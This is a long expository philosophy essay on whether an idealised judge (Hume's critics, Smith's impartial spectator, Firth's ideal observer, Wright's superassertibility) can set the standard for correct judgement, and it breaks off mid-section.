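# Can an idealised reasoner or judge serve as the standard for correct judgement?

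## What it means for a judge to set the standard

In philosophy, an idealised judge is an imaginary thinker who lacks some of the limits of real ones, such as ignorance, bias or shortage of time, and whose verdict philosophers treat as a standard for what real people ought to conclude. Plato examined a related idea, Adam Smith built a moral theory around an "impartial spectator" in the eighteenth century, and Roderick Firth gave the idealised judge its best-known modern form in 1952.

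A standard of correctness is whatever makes a judgement right or wrong, which is different from a way of finding out whether it is right. A pregnancy test, for example, can show that a woman is pregnant, but it does not make her pregnant. An idealised reasoner is a hypothetical thinker with some limits removed, and it becomes an idealised judge when someone uses its verdict on a question as a standard. The idealisation procedure is the list of steps that turns an actual thinker into the idealised one, such as telling her the facts, removing her stake in the outcome and giving her another month to think.

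### Three sample judgements

The number 8,051 is 83 times 97, so someone who claims that it is prime is wrong. The claim looks plausible because no prime below 80 divides the number, and a person checking by hand might well give up before finding a factor.

A guest tells a joke over dinner, and somebody at the table calls it funny.

A town council argues that a speed camera has made a junction safer, because accidents fell in the year after the council put it up. A critic objects that the council chose the junction after an unusually bad year, so accidents would probably have fallen anyway. Someone in the audience says the objection refutes the argument.

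Hardly anyone thinks that whether a number is prime is a matter of opinion. Most people would say that even a number too long for any human to write out either is prime or isn't. Jokes seem different. Wright (1995), in *Truth in Ethics*, uses comedy as his example of a subject in which truth cannot lie beyond human recognition. He can make no sense of a situation that is definitely funny but that humans could never, even in principle, recognise as funny.

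The objection to the council's argument is hard to classify. A flaw in an argument can go unnoticed for years, which suggests that whether an argument is refuted, like whether a number is prime, doesn't depend on anyone's judgement. But nobody has a procedure like long division for deciding whether an objection is strong enough, and whether it is strong enough seems to depend partly on how reasoners weigh things, which suggests that refutation does depend on judgement.

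### Why actual judges fall short

The verdicts of real people can't be the standard for correct judgement, though they would be the simplest one to use, because real people make mistakes. Suppose someone looks for divisors of 8,051, gives up after finding none up to 79, and calls the number prime. If that verdict set the standard, 8,051 would be prime even though it equals 83 times 97.

Judges also disagree, and then the standard produces contradictions. In Plato's *Euthyphro* (available in English from Perseus), Euthyphro proposes that the holy is whatever is dear to the gods. Socrates replies that the gods quarrel, so the same act will be dear to some and hateful to others, and therefore both holy and unholy. He adds that people settle disagreements about number, size and weight by calculating, measuring and weighing, but become enemies when they can't agree about right and wrong or good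 and bad.

Socrates then suggests revising Euthyphro's definition so that the holy is what all the gods love, the unholy is what they all hate, and whatever they disagree about is neither or both. Requiring unanimity is too strict for human judges. The dinner joke would not count as funny if one guest failed to laugh, and one person's careless division could affect whether 8,051 counts as prime. Judges who all agree can also share the same error. Ben-Moshe's *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory* gives the example of slaveholding societies, in which a spectator who applied the local standards fairly might still leave slaves out of the people whose interests count.

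So the natural move is to improve the judge. In Ben-Moshe's account of Smith, people ordinarily do this as they learn to see their own conduct through the eyes of onlookers. They discover that some onlookers are misinformed or have a personal stake, and they begin to imagine one with neither fault. We can similarly give the careless divider more paper and another hour, show the audience ten years of accident figures, and ask somebody with no seat on the council. Each improvement removes something we would have cited anyway to explain a bad verdict.

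This move is very common among philosophers who construct moral or other normative facts from people's responses. David Enoch observes in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook* that they rarely let all actual responses set the standard, and privilege some of them instead. Plato's gods play a similar role. Jason Kawall, in *Moral Response-Dependence, Ideal Observers, and the Motive of Duty* (2004), groups ideal observer theories with divine command theories because both characterise morality by the reactions of a certain kind of individual.

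### Three roles, and Plato's question

An improved judge can have three quite different roles.

A judge can be a constitutive standard, which means that the judge's verdicts make judgements correct. A club's committee has this role in deciding membership. An applicant is a member because the committee voted her in, and there was no earlier fact about her membership for the committee to get wrong.

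An idealised judge can be an indicator, in which case its verdicts are evidence of which judgements are correct, but something else makes them correct. In the same way, even a perfect thermometer would only indicate the temperature.

An idealised judge can also be an ideal to aim at, as a pianist may practise towards a recording she will never equal. An angry person may ask what she would conclude if she were calmer and better informed. She can do this without having a view on whether those conclusions would be correct because she would reach them, or whether she would merely tend to be right.

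A flawless calculator seems to be an indicator of whether 8,051 is prime, whereas an alert and unprejudiced audience seems more like a constitutive standard for whether the joke is funny. It is hard to say which role an ideal reasoner would have in assessing the objection to the council's argument.

Plato's *Euthyphro* contains the classic argument that even a perfect record can't show whether a judge is a constitutive standard or only an indicator. Suppose that the gods agree, and that they love all the holy things and nothing else. Socrates asks whether they love the holy because it is holy, or whether it is holy because they love it. He explains the question with simpler cases. A thing is a carried thing because somebody carries it, not the other way round. In the same way, a thing is dear to the gods because they love it. But Euthyphro agrees that the gods love the holy *because* it is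 holy. Its holiness therefore explains their love, whereas its being dear to them results from that love. So being holy and being dear to the gods must be different properties, even if exactly the same things have both. Socrates complains that Euthyphro has mentioned something that happens to holiness without saying what holiness is.

The argument depends on Euthyphro's concession. A more stubborn opponent would have insisted that the love comes first, and Socrates does not argue against that answer in the passage. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities* points out, neither man explains why his own order of explanation is the right one. Wright nonetheless named the two positions after them. On a Socratic view the best judgements track the facts, and on a Euthyphronic view they determine the facts. (This is a little hard on Euthyphro, who in the dialogue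 takes the Socratic side as soon as he understands the question.)

Piazza (2011), in *An Epistemology for the Platonist*, makes the point without the gods. Suppose that, in some subject, people in the best possible position to judge would judge every truth to be true and would make no false judgements. Realists and anti-realists can both accept this match between verdicts and truths. The realist will add that the best position is the one from which people can detect everything there is to detect, while the anti-realist will add that truth in that subject consists in being what those people would judge true.

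Even primality is open to both readings, at least in principle. John Divers and Alexander Miller have proposed that arithmetical truth depends on what mathematicians would judge in the best conditions. The proposal is attractive because numbers are abstract and have no effects on anybody, which makes it puzzling that mathematicians get them right so often. If what mathematicians would judge in the best conditions constitutes the truth, much of the puzzle goes away. Piazza argues that the proposal fails, but he needs to show more than that good mathematicians are reliable, since both sides accept that.

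### The schema and its open places

Proposals of this kind share a form:

*J is correct if and only if an idealised reasoner of kind K would judge J.*

"J" stands for any judgement. Wright's version, which he calls the Basic Equation, concerns qualities of things: x is F if and only if a subject S judges that x is F, under certain conditions. Peter Vallentyne's version in *Response-Dependence, Rigidification, and Objectivity* (1995) has separate blanks for the beings who respond and the conditions in which they respond. The schema isn't yet a theory, because three of its places are unfilled.

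If we define K as "a reasoner with whatever it takes to get J right", the schema is true for every J and explains nothing, because picking out K by her correct answers requires already knowing what a correct answer is. Ben-Moshe rejects such definitions as circular. Wright instead demands a substantial list of conditions, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the one he gives for colour. On this list, the surface is in full view, fairly still and not too far away, in the light of a cloudy summer noon. The observer is attentive, has normal eyesight and grasps the colour concept in question.

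For 8,051, we can easily give a substantial description of the judge as someone who divides by every prime up to 89, the largest that needs checking, and makes no mistakes. A description is harder to give for the joke. We can ask for a listener who knows the language and the references and isn't in mourning. But if we also ask for a good sense of humour, and mean by that a tendency to laugh at what is funny, the account is circular again. Requiring a judge who is "good at spotting refutations" would make the account of the speed camera case circular in the same way. Firth's ideal observer, who knows every non-ethical fact, is the most famous candidate for K in ethics.

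The schema concerns what a reasoner of kind K would judge if there were one, because there may never be one. But introducing such a reasoner can change the thing she is supposed to judge. In the standard example, a red chameleon sits on a green carpet in a dark room. An observer needs light to judge its colour well, but when she turns on the light, the chameleon turns green to match the carpet. The ideal observer would therefore judge it green, so the schema falsely implies that it was green even in the dark.

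The conditions that make a judge ideal can interfere with her response to a joke. If she knows every relevant fact in advance, including the punchline, she may not laugh at a very good joke.

Wright's repair puts the conditions first: *if* the ideal conditions hold, *then* the chameleon is green if and only if the observer judges it green. This removes the false result, but the repaired version has no consequences for cases in which the conditions do not hold, such as the chameleon in the dark. "An idealised reasoner would judge J" could also mean either that at least one reasoner of kind K would judge J or that all of them would. Firth wrote "any ideal observer", and the choice of "any" matters a good deal if two observers of kind K could judge differently.

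"If and only if" runs in both directions, so the schema leaves open Plato's question of which side explains the other. A philosopher who means the schema as a constitutive standard has to add that J is correct *because* the idealised reasoner would judge it. Someone who regards the judge as an indicator holds that the idealised reasoner would judge J because it is correct. Wright has proposed tests for deciding between these views, but philosophers disagree about whether any given subject passes them.

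### Warrant, defeater, successor

A warrant is support that makes a judgement reasonable to hold in a given state of information. If a bowl is labelled "sugar", the label gives you a warrant for believing that it holds sugar. A defeater is a further consideration that removes or outweighs a warrant. In this example, from the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Defeaters* (2021), the bowl holds salt, and the defeater is the taste of your coffee after you add some. Before you tasted the coffee, your belief was reasonable but false, so a judgement can be warranted without being correct.

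When you lose a justification through defeat rather than forgetting, McGrath explains, the ground is still there (the label is still on the bowl) but no longer supports the belief. He follows John Pollock in distinguishing two kinds of defeater. A rebutting defeater, such as the salty taste, is evidence against the conclusion itself. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the ground supports the conclusion. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning*, something looks red to you and then you learn that all the light around you is red. The thing may still be red, but its looking red is no longer a good reason to think so.

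The critic of the speed camera offers an undercutting defeater. She claims that a fall in accidents after a freak year is poor evidence that the camera did anything, but she does not claim that the junction is as dangerous as before. Her objection plainly fails if "refutes the argument" means "shows that the conclusion is false", but it may well succeed if it means "removes the support that the council offered". The council could respond by finding a dozen similar junctions that also had a freak year, got no camera, and saw no fall in accidents. This evidence would defeat the critic's defeater and restore much of the council's warrant. A judgement is undefeated if it has a warrant that no improvement in information or reasoning would remove.

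A successor to a given reasoner is one who has better information, more time, a better method or better self-checking. For example, an editor who rereads her page after a night's sleep is a successor to the tired editor who approved it the evening before. She may find a mistake she missed or nothing to change.

### Four positions

Philosophical views on what an idealised reasoner can settle fall roughly into four groups. Defenders of ideal observer theories, such as Firth, hold that a correct judgement is one that a fully qualified judge would approve. Others hold that a correct judgement is an undefeated one. The leading version of this view uses Wright's notion of superassertibility, which requires a warrant that survives all further scrutiny and every improvement of information. A third group holds that ideal reasoners set the standard for what it is rational to believe, but not for what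 is true. Realists, the fourth group, hold that the facts determine which judgements are correct, and that even the best possible judge only tracks those facts.

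## The view that correct means approved by a fully qualified judge

Philosophers who explain correctness by a qualified judge's approval have to say what qualifies the judge. They disagree about the qualifications, and about whether the judge should be a critic, an onlooker or an improved version of the person who has to choose.

### Hume's critics

David Hume, in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), began with two conflicting common-sense views. One is that there is no disputing about tastes, because a feeling isn't about anything beyond itself and so can't be mistaken. The other is that some tastes are plainly bad. Hume thought that calling John Ogilby, a minor seventeenth-century poet, Milton's equal was as absurd as claiming that a molehill is as high as Tenerife.

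Hume's solution is to list five faults that make a critic's taste unreliable, much as a fever makes a man unable to trust his palate. A critic without delicacy notices only the coarser qualities of a work. One without practice is confused and hesitant, and one who has never compared works admires trivial things because he has seen nothing better. A prejudiced critic can't forget that the author is his friend or rival, or that the customs in the poem aren't his own. A critic without good sense can't follow the design of a work or tell whether it suits its purpose. Few people are free of all five faults, and Hume calls the joint verdict of those few "the true standard of taste and beauty".

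Hume illustrates delicacy with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen taste a barrel of wine. Both call it good, except that one tastes a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. Everybody laughs at them until someone empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather thong.

In Hume's story, the key was in the barrel before the kinsmen tasted the wine, which makes them look like indicators of something already there. But the key confirms only that the wine contained traces of leather and iron, not that the traces made it worse. Hume thinks beauty belongs to feeling, although some qualities in objects are naturally suited to produce that feeling. So his critics seem both to detect qualities that are already there and to settle, by their pleasure or displeasure, what those qualities are worth.

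Hume admits that it is awkward to say how we can recognise such critics, but he answers that this is a question of fact. Two people can investigate whether a critic is prejudiced without first agreeing about the poem, so the standard isn't circular. This answer works less well for delicacy. Hume says that the best test of delicacy is how someone responds to works that many nations and ages have admired, which seems to use good poems to pick the judges who determine which poems are good. He could reply that long admiration is also a fact, which we can check as we can check a critic's friendships.

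Even perfect critics would not settle every question of taste. A man may prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty. Hume sees no fault in any of these preferences and thinks there is no standard for choosing between them.

### Adam Smith's spectator

Hume's friend Adam Smith applied a similar idea to conduct in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759). He wrote that we can see our own affairs in their proper proportions only by consulting a "judge within". He compared this to an appeal court, where we can appeal against other people's judgement of us to an imagined spectator who is impartial and well informed. For example, a man whom the whole town blames for a theft he didn't commit can appeal to this spectator, who knows he was elsewhere.

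As Ben-Moshe explains, the spectator reaches his verdict by imagining himself in the other person's situation and comparing what he feels with what that person feels. If the feelings match, he approves. He does not approve of somebody who flies into a rage over a spilled drink, because he would feel only mild annoyance when imagining the spill.

Adam Smith seems to have thought that the right reaction varies somewhat between societies. He remarked that the same spending would look miserly in a Polish nobleman and extravagant in a citizen of Amsterdam. But he also called the spectator a representative of mankind. Ben-Moshe reconciles the two remarks by describing two stages. People first learn to imagine a spectator who applies their own society's standards fairly, and then one who belongs to no particular society and can overrule the first. On this account, custom can settle how thrifty a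 nobleman should be, but not whether he may own slaves.

Kawall (2006), in *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories*, notes that scholars disagree about whether Hume and Adam Smith held ideal observer theories, although both were clearly forerunners. Firth clearly did hold such a theory.

### Firth's ideal observer, trait by trait

Firth's paper *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952) is an account of what moral words mean. On Firth's view, to call an act right is to say that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way. He chose the observer's traits by looking at the faults people already cite when they dismiss a moral opinion and imagining someone with none of them. His contemporary Richard Brandt used a similar judge mainly as a standard for which moral judgements are correct.

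*Are moral reasons response-dependent?* (Jaffro 2015) gives an example that shows what each trait does. Someone, whom we can call Ruth, hates the gnomes in her neighbour's garden and has to decide whether to tell him. Suppose she thinks she ought to.

The ideal observer is omniscient about non-ethical facts, which removes ignorance. Ruth, for example, may not know that her neighbour is extremely sensitive about his gnomes, but the observer would. Requiring knowledge of only the relevant facts would be more modest, but it would build moral assumptions into the definition, because which facts are relevant is partly a moral question. If the observer knows everything, Firth can define a relevant fact afterwards as one that affects the observer's reaction. Taliaferro (2005) points out in *Ideal Observer Theories of Ethics* that restricting the omniscience to non-ethical facts keeps the definition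 from being circular.

He is also omnipercipient, meaning he vividly imagines all these facts at once, including how things are for everyone involved. Ruth may know that her neighbour will be hurt without picturing him bringing the gnomes indoors that evening.

The fully qualified judge is disinterested, meaning he has no stake of his own. He can want gardens in general to be pleasant, but he can't especially want to improve the view from Ruth's kitchen.

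Being dispassionate removes a different kind of bias. Ruth is still angry about the neighbour's dog, and her anger could distort her judgement even if she were about to move away and had nothing to gain. Rankin (2010), in *A Substantive Revision to Firth's Ideal Observer Theory*, argues that the judge should be passionate, because passion motivates people to act and keeps moral decisions within human reach. But Firth excluded only emotions directed at particular people as such, like jealousy and personal hatred, so his observer can still be moved by anyone's suffering.

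The observer is consistent, so he always reacts the same way to the same act. Ruth, by contrast, thinks on Monday that honesty matters most and on Tuesday that kindness does, although she has learned nothing in between.

Finally, the observer is in other respects a normal human being. This requirement is the vaguest on the list, and it may be the most important, because the observer approves or disapproves of things only through his normal human psychology. Without it, a mind that knew everything and had no personal attachments might be indifferent to everything, even murder.

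Firth accepted that any plausible description of such an observer would be "a partial description of God". Ben-Moshe takes this as a sign that Firth idealised too much, because it is unclear how we could know the reactions of someone so unlike us, or why those reactions should bind us.

### Why advice replaced imitation

Firth's observer approves or disapproves of what other people do. Using an ideal person as a model to copy might seem simpler. Many virtue ethicists have said that an act is right if and only if a virtuous person would do it in the circumstances.

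Kawall (2002), in *Virtue Theory and Ideal Observers*, gives several counterexamples to the view that an act is right if and only if a virtuous person would do it in the same circumstances. Oedipus was presumably virtuous, and he slept with his mother because he didn't know who she was. A saint on a hallucinogen might throw a child off a tall building to help her fly. Both acts meet the standard, but both are wrong. The standard also excludes some right acts. Suppose an addict with a high tolerance for a drug takes a dose that would incapacitate any virtuous person, and then rescues a child from a burning house. No virtuous person in his state could have done this, so by this standard the rescue wasn't right. Kawall concludes that we should instead ask what a fully informed, unimpaired and virtuous observer would judge.

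Copying a better person also fails when they could safely do something that you can't. The philosopher Michael Smith, who wrote *The Moral Problem* (1994), borrows an example from Gary Watson. After a humiliating defeat, a squash player badly wants to hit his opponent with his racket. A fully rational player would walk over and shake hands. But if the actual player gets close enough to shake hands, he will hit his opponent, so he should leave the court instead.

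Peter Railton had already built this point into his account of what is good for a person, in *Moral Realism* (1986). His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk, not realising that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. Railton imagines an improved Lonnie, "Lonnie-Plus", who knows everything about Lonnie's body and situation and reasons flawlessly. The test is what Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want if he were about to be in Lonnie's position, which is clear fluids. It doesn't matter what Lonnie-Plus would drink himself, because he may not be thirsty.

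Michael Smith uses the same structure for reasons to act. In his terms, the fully rational version of you is in the "evaluating" world and forms desires about what the actual you should do in the "evaluated" world. Jaffro quotes Smith's reply to an objection about depression. Smith says that a depressed woman's reasons depend on what her rational self would want her to do while she is depressed, which may be quite different from what her rational self would do.

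Jaffro thinks that this reply has serious drawbacks for Michael Smith. If the adviser makes allowances for your weaknesses, he may recommend caution where morality seems to demand more. Michael Smith also holds that a reason for one person is a reason for everybody in the same circumstances, which becomes harder to maintain unless a person's weaknesses count among the circumstances. Jaffro suspects that a Kantian would find that hard to accept. It seems that most other people could reasonably accept these consequences. A squash player should shake hands if he can trust himself and go home if he can't, though in the second case he also has a good reason to work on his temper.

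### An adviser considers the gnomes

In Michael Smith's theory, Ruth tests the judgement that she ought to tell her neighbour she hates his gnomes by consulting an adviser. The adviser is Ruth herself with no false beliefs, all the relevant true ones, and desires that fit together as well as possible.

We start by correcting her beliefs, using considerations that Jaffro lists. The neighbour has a right to put what he likes in his own garden. He will be very sad if she criticises it. And if she mentions the gnomes, she will have to mention the dog too, and living next door to him will then be even harder.

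Next we make her desires coherent. Ruth wants to be honest and to live in peace. When she thinks about why she values honesty, she finds that she cares about not misleading people who rely on her. Nobody is relying on her opinion of the gnomes, so her silence would mislead no one. She therefore no longer has support for her desire to speak, though she still has it for her desire for peace.

Finally, we ask what the improved Ruth wants the actual Ruth to do. The improved Ruth might be able to raise the subject kindly, but the actual Ruth has a short temper and would soon be shouting about the dog. The improved Ruth therefore wants her to keep quiet, so the judgement that the actual Ruth ought to speak is incorrect.

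A change in the facts can change the result. If the neighbour were about to enter a garden competition and asked for her honest opinion, he would be relying on her, and the adviser might want her to tell him what she thinks.

The procedure seems to give a clear answer because we are told which of Ruth's desires survive reflection. Somebody who valued candour for its own sake might have reached the opposite conclusion. Jaffro makes the related complaint that our beliefs about what an ideal agent would want depend entirely on the moral ideas we already have, such as rights, politeness or the Stoics' views about other people's defects.

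### What the view explains

An ideal observer theory allows moral judgements to be mistaken while still making right and wrong depend on minds. People argue about right and wrong as if one side could be mistaken, and they change their minds when they discover that they were misinformed or biased. If "right" meant "approved of by me", Ruth could hardly be wrong. On an ideal observer theory, Ruth and her whole society can be wrong, because both may fail to meet the conditions for judging well. It is also hard to see how anything could matter in a world without minds. The theory needs only minds and the ways in which they would respond, whereas if "right" referred to facts that had nothing to do with anyone's responses, we would have to explain what those facts are and how we learn about them.

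Kawall's 2006 paper reproduces Brandt's list of further merits of Firth's theory. In Brandt's view, the theory explains why feelings, especially sympathy, have a proper place in moral thinking, and how two people can disagree about an act even when they agree about what kind of act it is. It also explains why we value advice from knowledgeable, impartial and consistent people, and why we give up old opinions that we now attribute to self-interest.

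Taliaferro reports another argument for putting impartiality, knowledge and sympathetic awareness at the centre of morality. The argument is that it would be very odd to disapprove of an act while believing that you would approve of it if you were impartial, knew more of the relevant facts and understood how everyone involved felt. A realist can agree that this would be odd and explain it just as well, because it makes little sense to ignore the improved you if she is more likely to be right. A realist can explain our respect for knowledgeable and impartial advisers in the same way. These arguments support using an idealised judge, but they don't show that the judge's approval makes an act right.

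### Does choosing the traits presuppose the answers?

Impartiality looks like a moral ideal. If it is one, Firth has used a moral view to select the judge whose reactions are supposed to explain what morality is. Taliaferro describes this as a recurrent charge against ideal observer theories. He contrasts it with another common objection, that impartiality isn't desirable because we have special duties to friends and family. If philosophers disagree about whether impartiality is morally desirable, he suggests, it isn't an obvious moral ideal. This doesn't help much, because impartiality could be a moral ideal even if philosophers disagree about it.

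Firth's method provides a better reply. He can say that, in moral practice, people discount the opinions of the ignorant and the biased, and anyone can report this without endorsing the practice. This removes the circularity, but it makes the standard depend on our practice. If people had always discounted the opinions of women, the same method would have produced an ideal observer who was a man.

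Kawall's dissertation, *Virtues, Ideal Observers, and the Foundations of Normativity*, adds a step that might help with this. There, the ideal observers are those whose traits a group of "semi-ideal" observers would consider ideal, and the semi-ideal observers are those whose traits psychologically healthy humans consider ideal. A prejudice in ordinary people then has to get past a better class of judge before it can affect the final list. But "healthy" may contain a value judgement too, and the prejudice could influence who counts as semi-ideal. (Joe Carlsmith has pressed a regress of this general kind against idealised judges.)

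Michael Smith (2025), in *The Ethics of Agency*, tries to derive the traits from what it is to be an agent. He defines an agent as a being that can find out what the world is like and realise its desires in it. An ideal agent has both abilities to the greatest possible degree and has them robustly, meaning it would still have them if things had gone slightly differently.

You don't have these abilities robustly if you will have them tomorrow only because you happen not to feel like deceiving or sabotaging yourself today. So an ideal agent must want to have the abilities and want not to interfere with its own use of them. Other people can also deceive and sabotage you, and you needed their help to develop the abilities. He concludes that ideal agents exist only in the company of other ideal agents, all of whom want everyone to have such abilities and want not to interfere with anyone's use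 of them. Your reasons come from what your ideal counterpart would want you to do in your circumstances, so everyone has a reason to help others and a reason not to interfere with them, whatever else they want.

If this works, a description of the judge that contains no moral terms leads to moral conclusions. The argument depends heavily on the word "robustly". An agent with high walls and good weapons might be safe from interference without anyone's goodwill. Michael Smith could answer that the agent was lucky to have the walls, but a sceptic may wonder why an ideal agent has to be free of that kind of luck. The conclusions are also vague, as Smith admits, because causing pain doesn't stop being interference at any precise point on the scale from agony to the faintest pain. Even a successful derivation of the judge's traits would not answer Enoch's question of why we should idealise at all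 if the judge isn't tracking independent facts.

### Can one mind know what every life is like?

Railton's adviser has to compare the lives a person could lead. David Sobel argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that no single adviser could do this properly. Some things about a life, such as what it is like to be a parent or to lose your faith, are hard to appreciate unless you have lived through them. So the adviser apparently has to experience the lives rather than rely on descriptions.

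On the serial model, the judge lives one life after another and remembers them all. But suppose one of the options is life in a remote village whose inhabitants have never seen a city and don't miss it. If she remembers twenty years in Paris, she can't find out what that life is like for someone who has never left the village.

In the amnesia model, the adviser lives one life, forgets it, lives the next, and recovers all her memories at the end. Her earlier lives therefore don't affect how she experiences later ones, but she compares them just after remembering several hundred lives at once. Sobel saw no reason to trust her preferences at that moment, since she might be in shock, or so jaded that no ordinary life appealed to her.

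Connie Rosati, in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), added that the adviser needs more than information. Appreciating a contemplative life takes a different temperament from appreciating a life of risk. If we give the adviser whatever she needs to feel the attraction of every life, she may no longer have much of your personality, and then it is unclear why her preferences should have any authority over you.

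An obvious reply is to require less information. Kawall notes that Brandt and Thomas Carson require a judge to be fully informed only about the case at hand. Ruth's adviser has to know about gnomes, the neighbour and Ruth's temper, but needn't have lived as a Carthusian monk. This seems right for most choices, but it helps less with those where people most want a good adviser, such as whether to have children or enter a monastery.

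Another reply to Sobel is that he describes the limits of human minds, which the adviser needn't share. A more powerful mind could perhaps remember a thousand lives without being overwhelmed by any of them. But this makes Rosati's problem worse, since such a mind would be even less like yours. This is less of a problem for Firth, whose observer also has to understand many points of view at once but isn't meant to get its authority from being a version of you. Sobel's and Rosati's objections are therefore stronger against theories about what is good for a person than against Firth's theory about what is morally right.

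### Can we know what the judge would say?

A different worry about Firth's omniscient observer is that ordinary people have no way of finding out what he would approve of. Kawall discusses two versions. Linda Zagzebski finds it hard to imagine how we would respond if we were omniscient. Geoffrey Sayre-McCord describes the other version, that an ideal observer would take account of so many subtle and distant effects that we couldn't begin to anticipate her reactions. He presents this as a concern that shaped Hume's moral theory, not as his own objection.

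Kawall replies that we need only predict the observer's reactions, and that prediction doesn't require sharing her point of view. People can predict what a bat will do without being able to echolocate. We also don't need to be certain, since most philosophers no longer think that knowledge of any kind requires certainty. It is enough that our predictions are usually right and that we can give reasons for them. We can be fairly confident, for example, that she would disapprove of torture.

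One objection is that an omniscient observer might care about something that has never occurred to us. Her approval of a white lie might depend, for example, on the weather on a planet of Alpha Centauri. Kawall sees no reason to take this possibility seriously. He points to exceptionally good people such as Dorothy Day, who co-founded the Catholic Worker movement and a house for the homeless in New York during the Depression. Day knew a great deal about poverty, and there is no sign that the movements of comets influenced her decisions. Kawall thinks the objector must explain why more information or greater virtue would have changed her priorities.

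This is persuasive about comets, but less so about errors that a whole society shares, such as the approval of slavery. Anyone who had used the opinions of admired slaveholders to predict the ideal observer's would have been confidently wrong. Kawall accepts that exemplary people are fallible, and he recommends talking to people with different perspectives to expose hidden biases, which would have helped if the slaveholders had listened to the slaves.

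Kawall also argues that the objection mistakes a standard for a method of making decisions. Firth never told anyone to imagine being omniscient. A father who runs into a burning house to save his child doesn't stop to consider what an ideal observer would think, and the observer may approve of him more because he doesn't. Sometimes nobody can work out the observer's verdict, perhaps because a skilled liar has hidden the facts. Kawall doesn't think this problem is unique to the theory, because utilitarians can't always predict consequences and Kantians can't always tell which maxims could be universal laws.

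The remaining worry is that people will be blamed for failing to meet a standard they couldn't see. Kawall answers it by separating right acts from justified ones. In an example from his 2002 paper, you give somebody a pill that you have good reason to think is aspirin, but it is actually arsenic. An ideal observer would not call this act right, but she needn't blame you, because she would know what you could have found out.

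## The view that correct means beyond defeat by better reasoning

Firth's account of which moral opinions are correct depends on a description of a perfect judge. Other philosophers have tried to do without one by calling a judgement correct if it would keep holding up as people learned more and reasoned better, even if nobody ever became perfect. They usually present this as a theory of truth, and by "correct" they mean "true".

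### From the end of inquiry to good conditions

Charles Sanders Peirce, the American founder of pragmatism, wrote in *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (1878) that the truth is the opinion "fated to be ultimately agreed to by all who investigate". One of his examples was the speed of light, which one person measures from the eclipses of Jupiter's moons, another from the apparent shifts of the stars, and a third with laboratory apparatus. Their results differ at first but converge as each improves his method.

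Peirce knew that some facts seem lost for good, such as the contents of books that no longer exist. He replied that it was unphilosophical to suppose that a question with a clear meaning would stay unanswered after enough investigation. This sounds more like a hope than an argument. He also saw that the human race might die out while still wrong about something, so he appealed to what investigators would agree on if they carried on for long enough.

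William James, Peirce's friend, described absolute truth as what no further experience will ever alter. *The Truth According to James* (2004) describes this view as closely related to Wright's, and says that James developed it in response to past events that left no traces.

Hilary Putnam revived the idea in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), proposing that a statement is true if people would be justified in accepting it under ideal conditions for investigating it. He compared these conditions to a frictionless plane, which nobody can build but physicists can approximate closely enough for the idea to be useful.

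Putnam disliked reading this as an appeal to a finished science that contains the answer to everything, although it can sound like one. *Superassertibility and Asymptotic Truth* (1999) explains that he was bothered by that reading's "utopian" idea of a limit beyond human reach. He later gave the example of judging whether there is a chair in his study. The ideal conditions are to be in the study, in good light, with normal eyesight and a clear head, and to look. Every statement has its own ideal conditions, and some are easy to reach.

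It is harder to describe the ideal conditions for deciding whether the critic's objection refutes the council's argument about the speed camera. We seem to understand what would make the conditions better without understanding what would make them ideal. Figures from twelve similar junctions would be better than figures from six, and twenty would be better still, but there is no number at which the conditions become ideal.

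### Wright's definition and its quantifiers

Wright's notion of superassertibility, in *Truth and Objectivity* (1992), requires a warrant that survives every improvement, but it doesn't require a perfect state of information. The warrant has to withstand new evidence and "arbitrarily close scrutiny of its pedigree", in the wording that Hoffmann quotes in *Truth, Superassertability, and Conceivability*.

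A warrant can also fail because the evidence was never there. Suppose you see puddles in the street and conclude that it rained in the night, but then discover that the puddles were an optical illusion. Wright (2012), in *Meaning and Assertibility*, borrows this case from Paolo Casalegno, who pointed out that nobody could list everything that might spoil the inference from puddles to rain. (Somebody might have washed the street, the police might have used water cannon, or an aqueduct might have leaked.) Wright's definition of superassertibility doesn't need such a list, because it covers every improvement at once:

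*p is superassertible if and only if some attainable state of information s warrants p, and every attainable state t that improves on s also warrants p.*

If W(s, p) means that s warrants p, and s and t range over attainable states, we can write this as:

*∃s [W(s, p) and ∀t (if t improves on s, then W(t, p))]*

If we reversed the order of "some" and "every", p would only need a warrant in some improvement of every state. A jury might change its mind after each new witness and never run out of witnesses. However much it had heard, it would later have grounds for a guilty verdict, and later still for an acquittal. Both verdicts would pass the reversed test, but neither would be superassertible.

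The definition doesn't require a last state of information. The sequence 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, ... has no last term, but every term after the hundredth is smaller than 0.01. Similarly, a judgement can be beyond defeat from some point onwards even though there is always more to learn. This makes the view useful against the objection that every reasoner has a better successor. A final-state theory, by contrast, requires a state that contains everything and warrants p. If a state containing everything existed and improved on all the others, the two theories would agree, because a warrant that survived every improvement would survive in that state, and no further improvement could defeat a warrant held there.

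It also matters which states count as attainable. In *Response to Commentators*, Wright (1996) counts the states that the world, as it actually is, would produce in a suitably receptive person who investigated. These can include states that nobody actually reaches, but they don't include every state we can imagine. For example, we can imagine a chemist who tests the salt in the sugar bowl and reports that it is sugar. If no investigation would lead to that report, it doesn't threaten the judgement that the bowl holds salt.

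"Improves on" has to mean something like having more evidence, checking more carefully and reasoning better, because the definition would be circular if it meant "gets closer to the truth". The definition also takes for granted what counts as a warrant. Someone who believed whatever he read in the tea leaves, and accepted no other evidence, would have warrants by his own standards that nobody could defeat. Wright therefore needs a reason to reject those standards other than that tea leaves lead to false beliefs.

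A claim p and its negation can't both be superassertible if people can always pool their information. If one state of information permanently warranted p and another permanently warranted not-p, a state that improved on both would have to warrant both, which is absurd. But the definition of superassertibility doesn't guarantee that people who started with different information could pool what they know, so it leaves open whether better reasoners would agree.

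### A red wall, a lamp and a switch

You walk into a gallery and see a wall that looks red. This gives you a warrant for believing that it is red.

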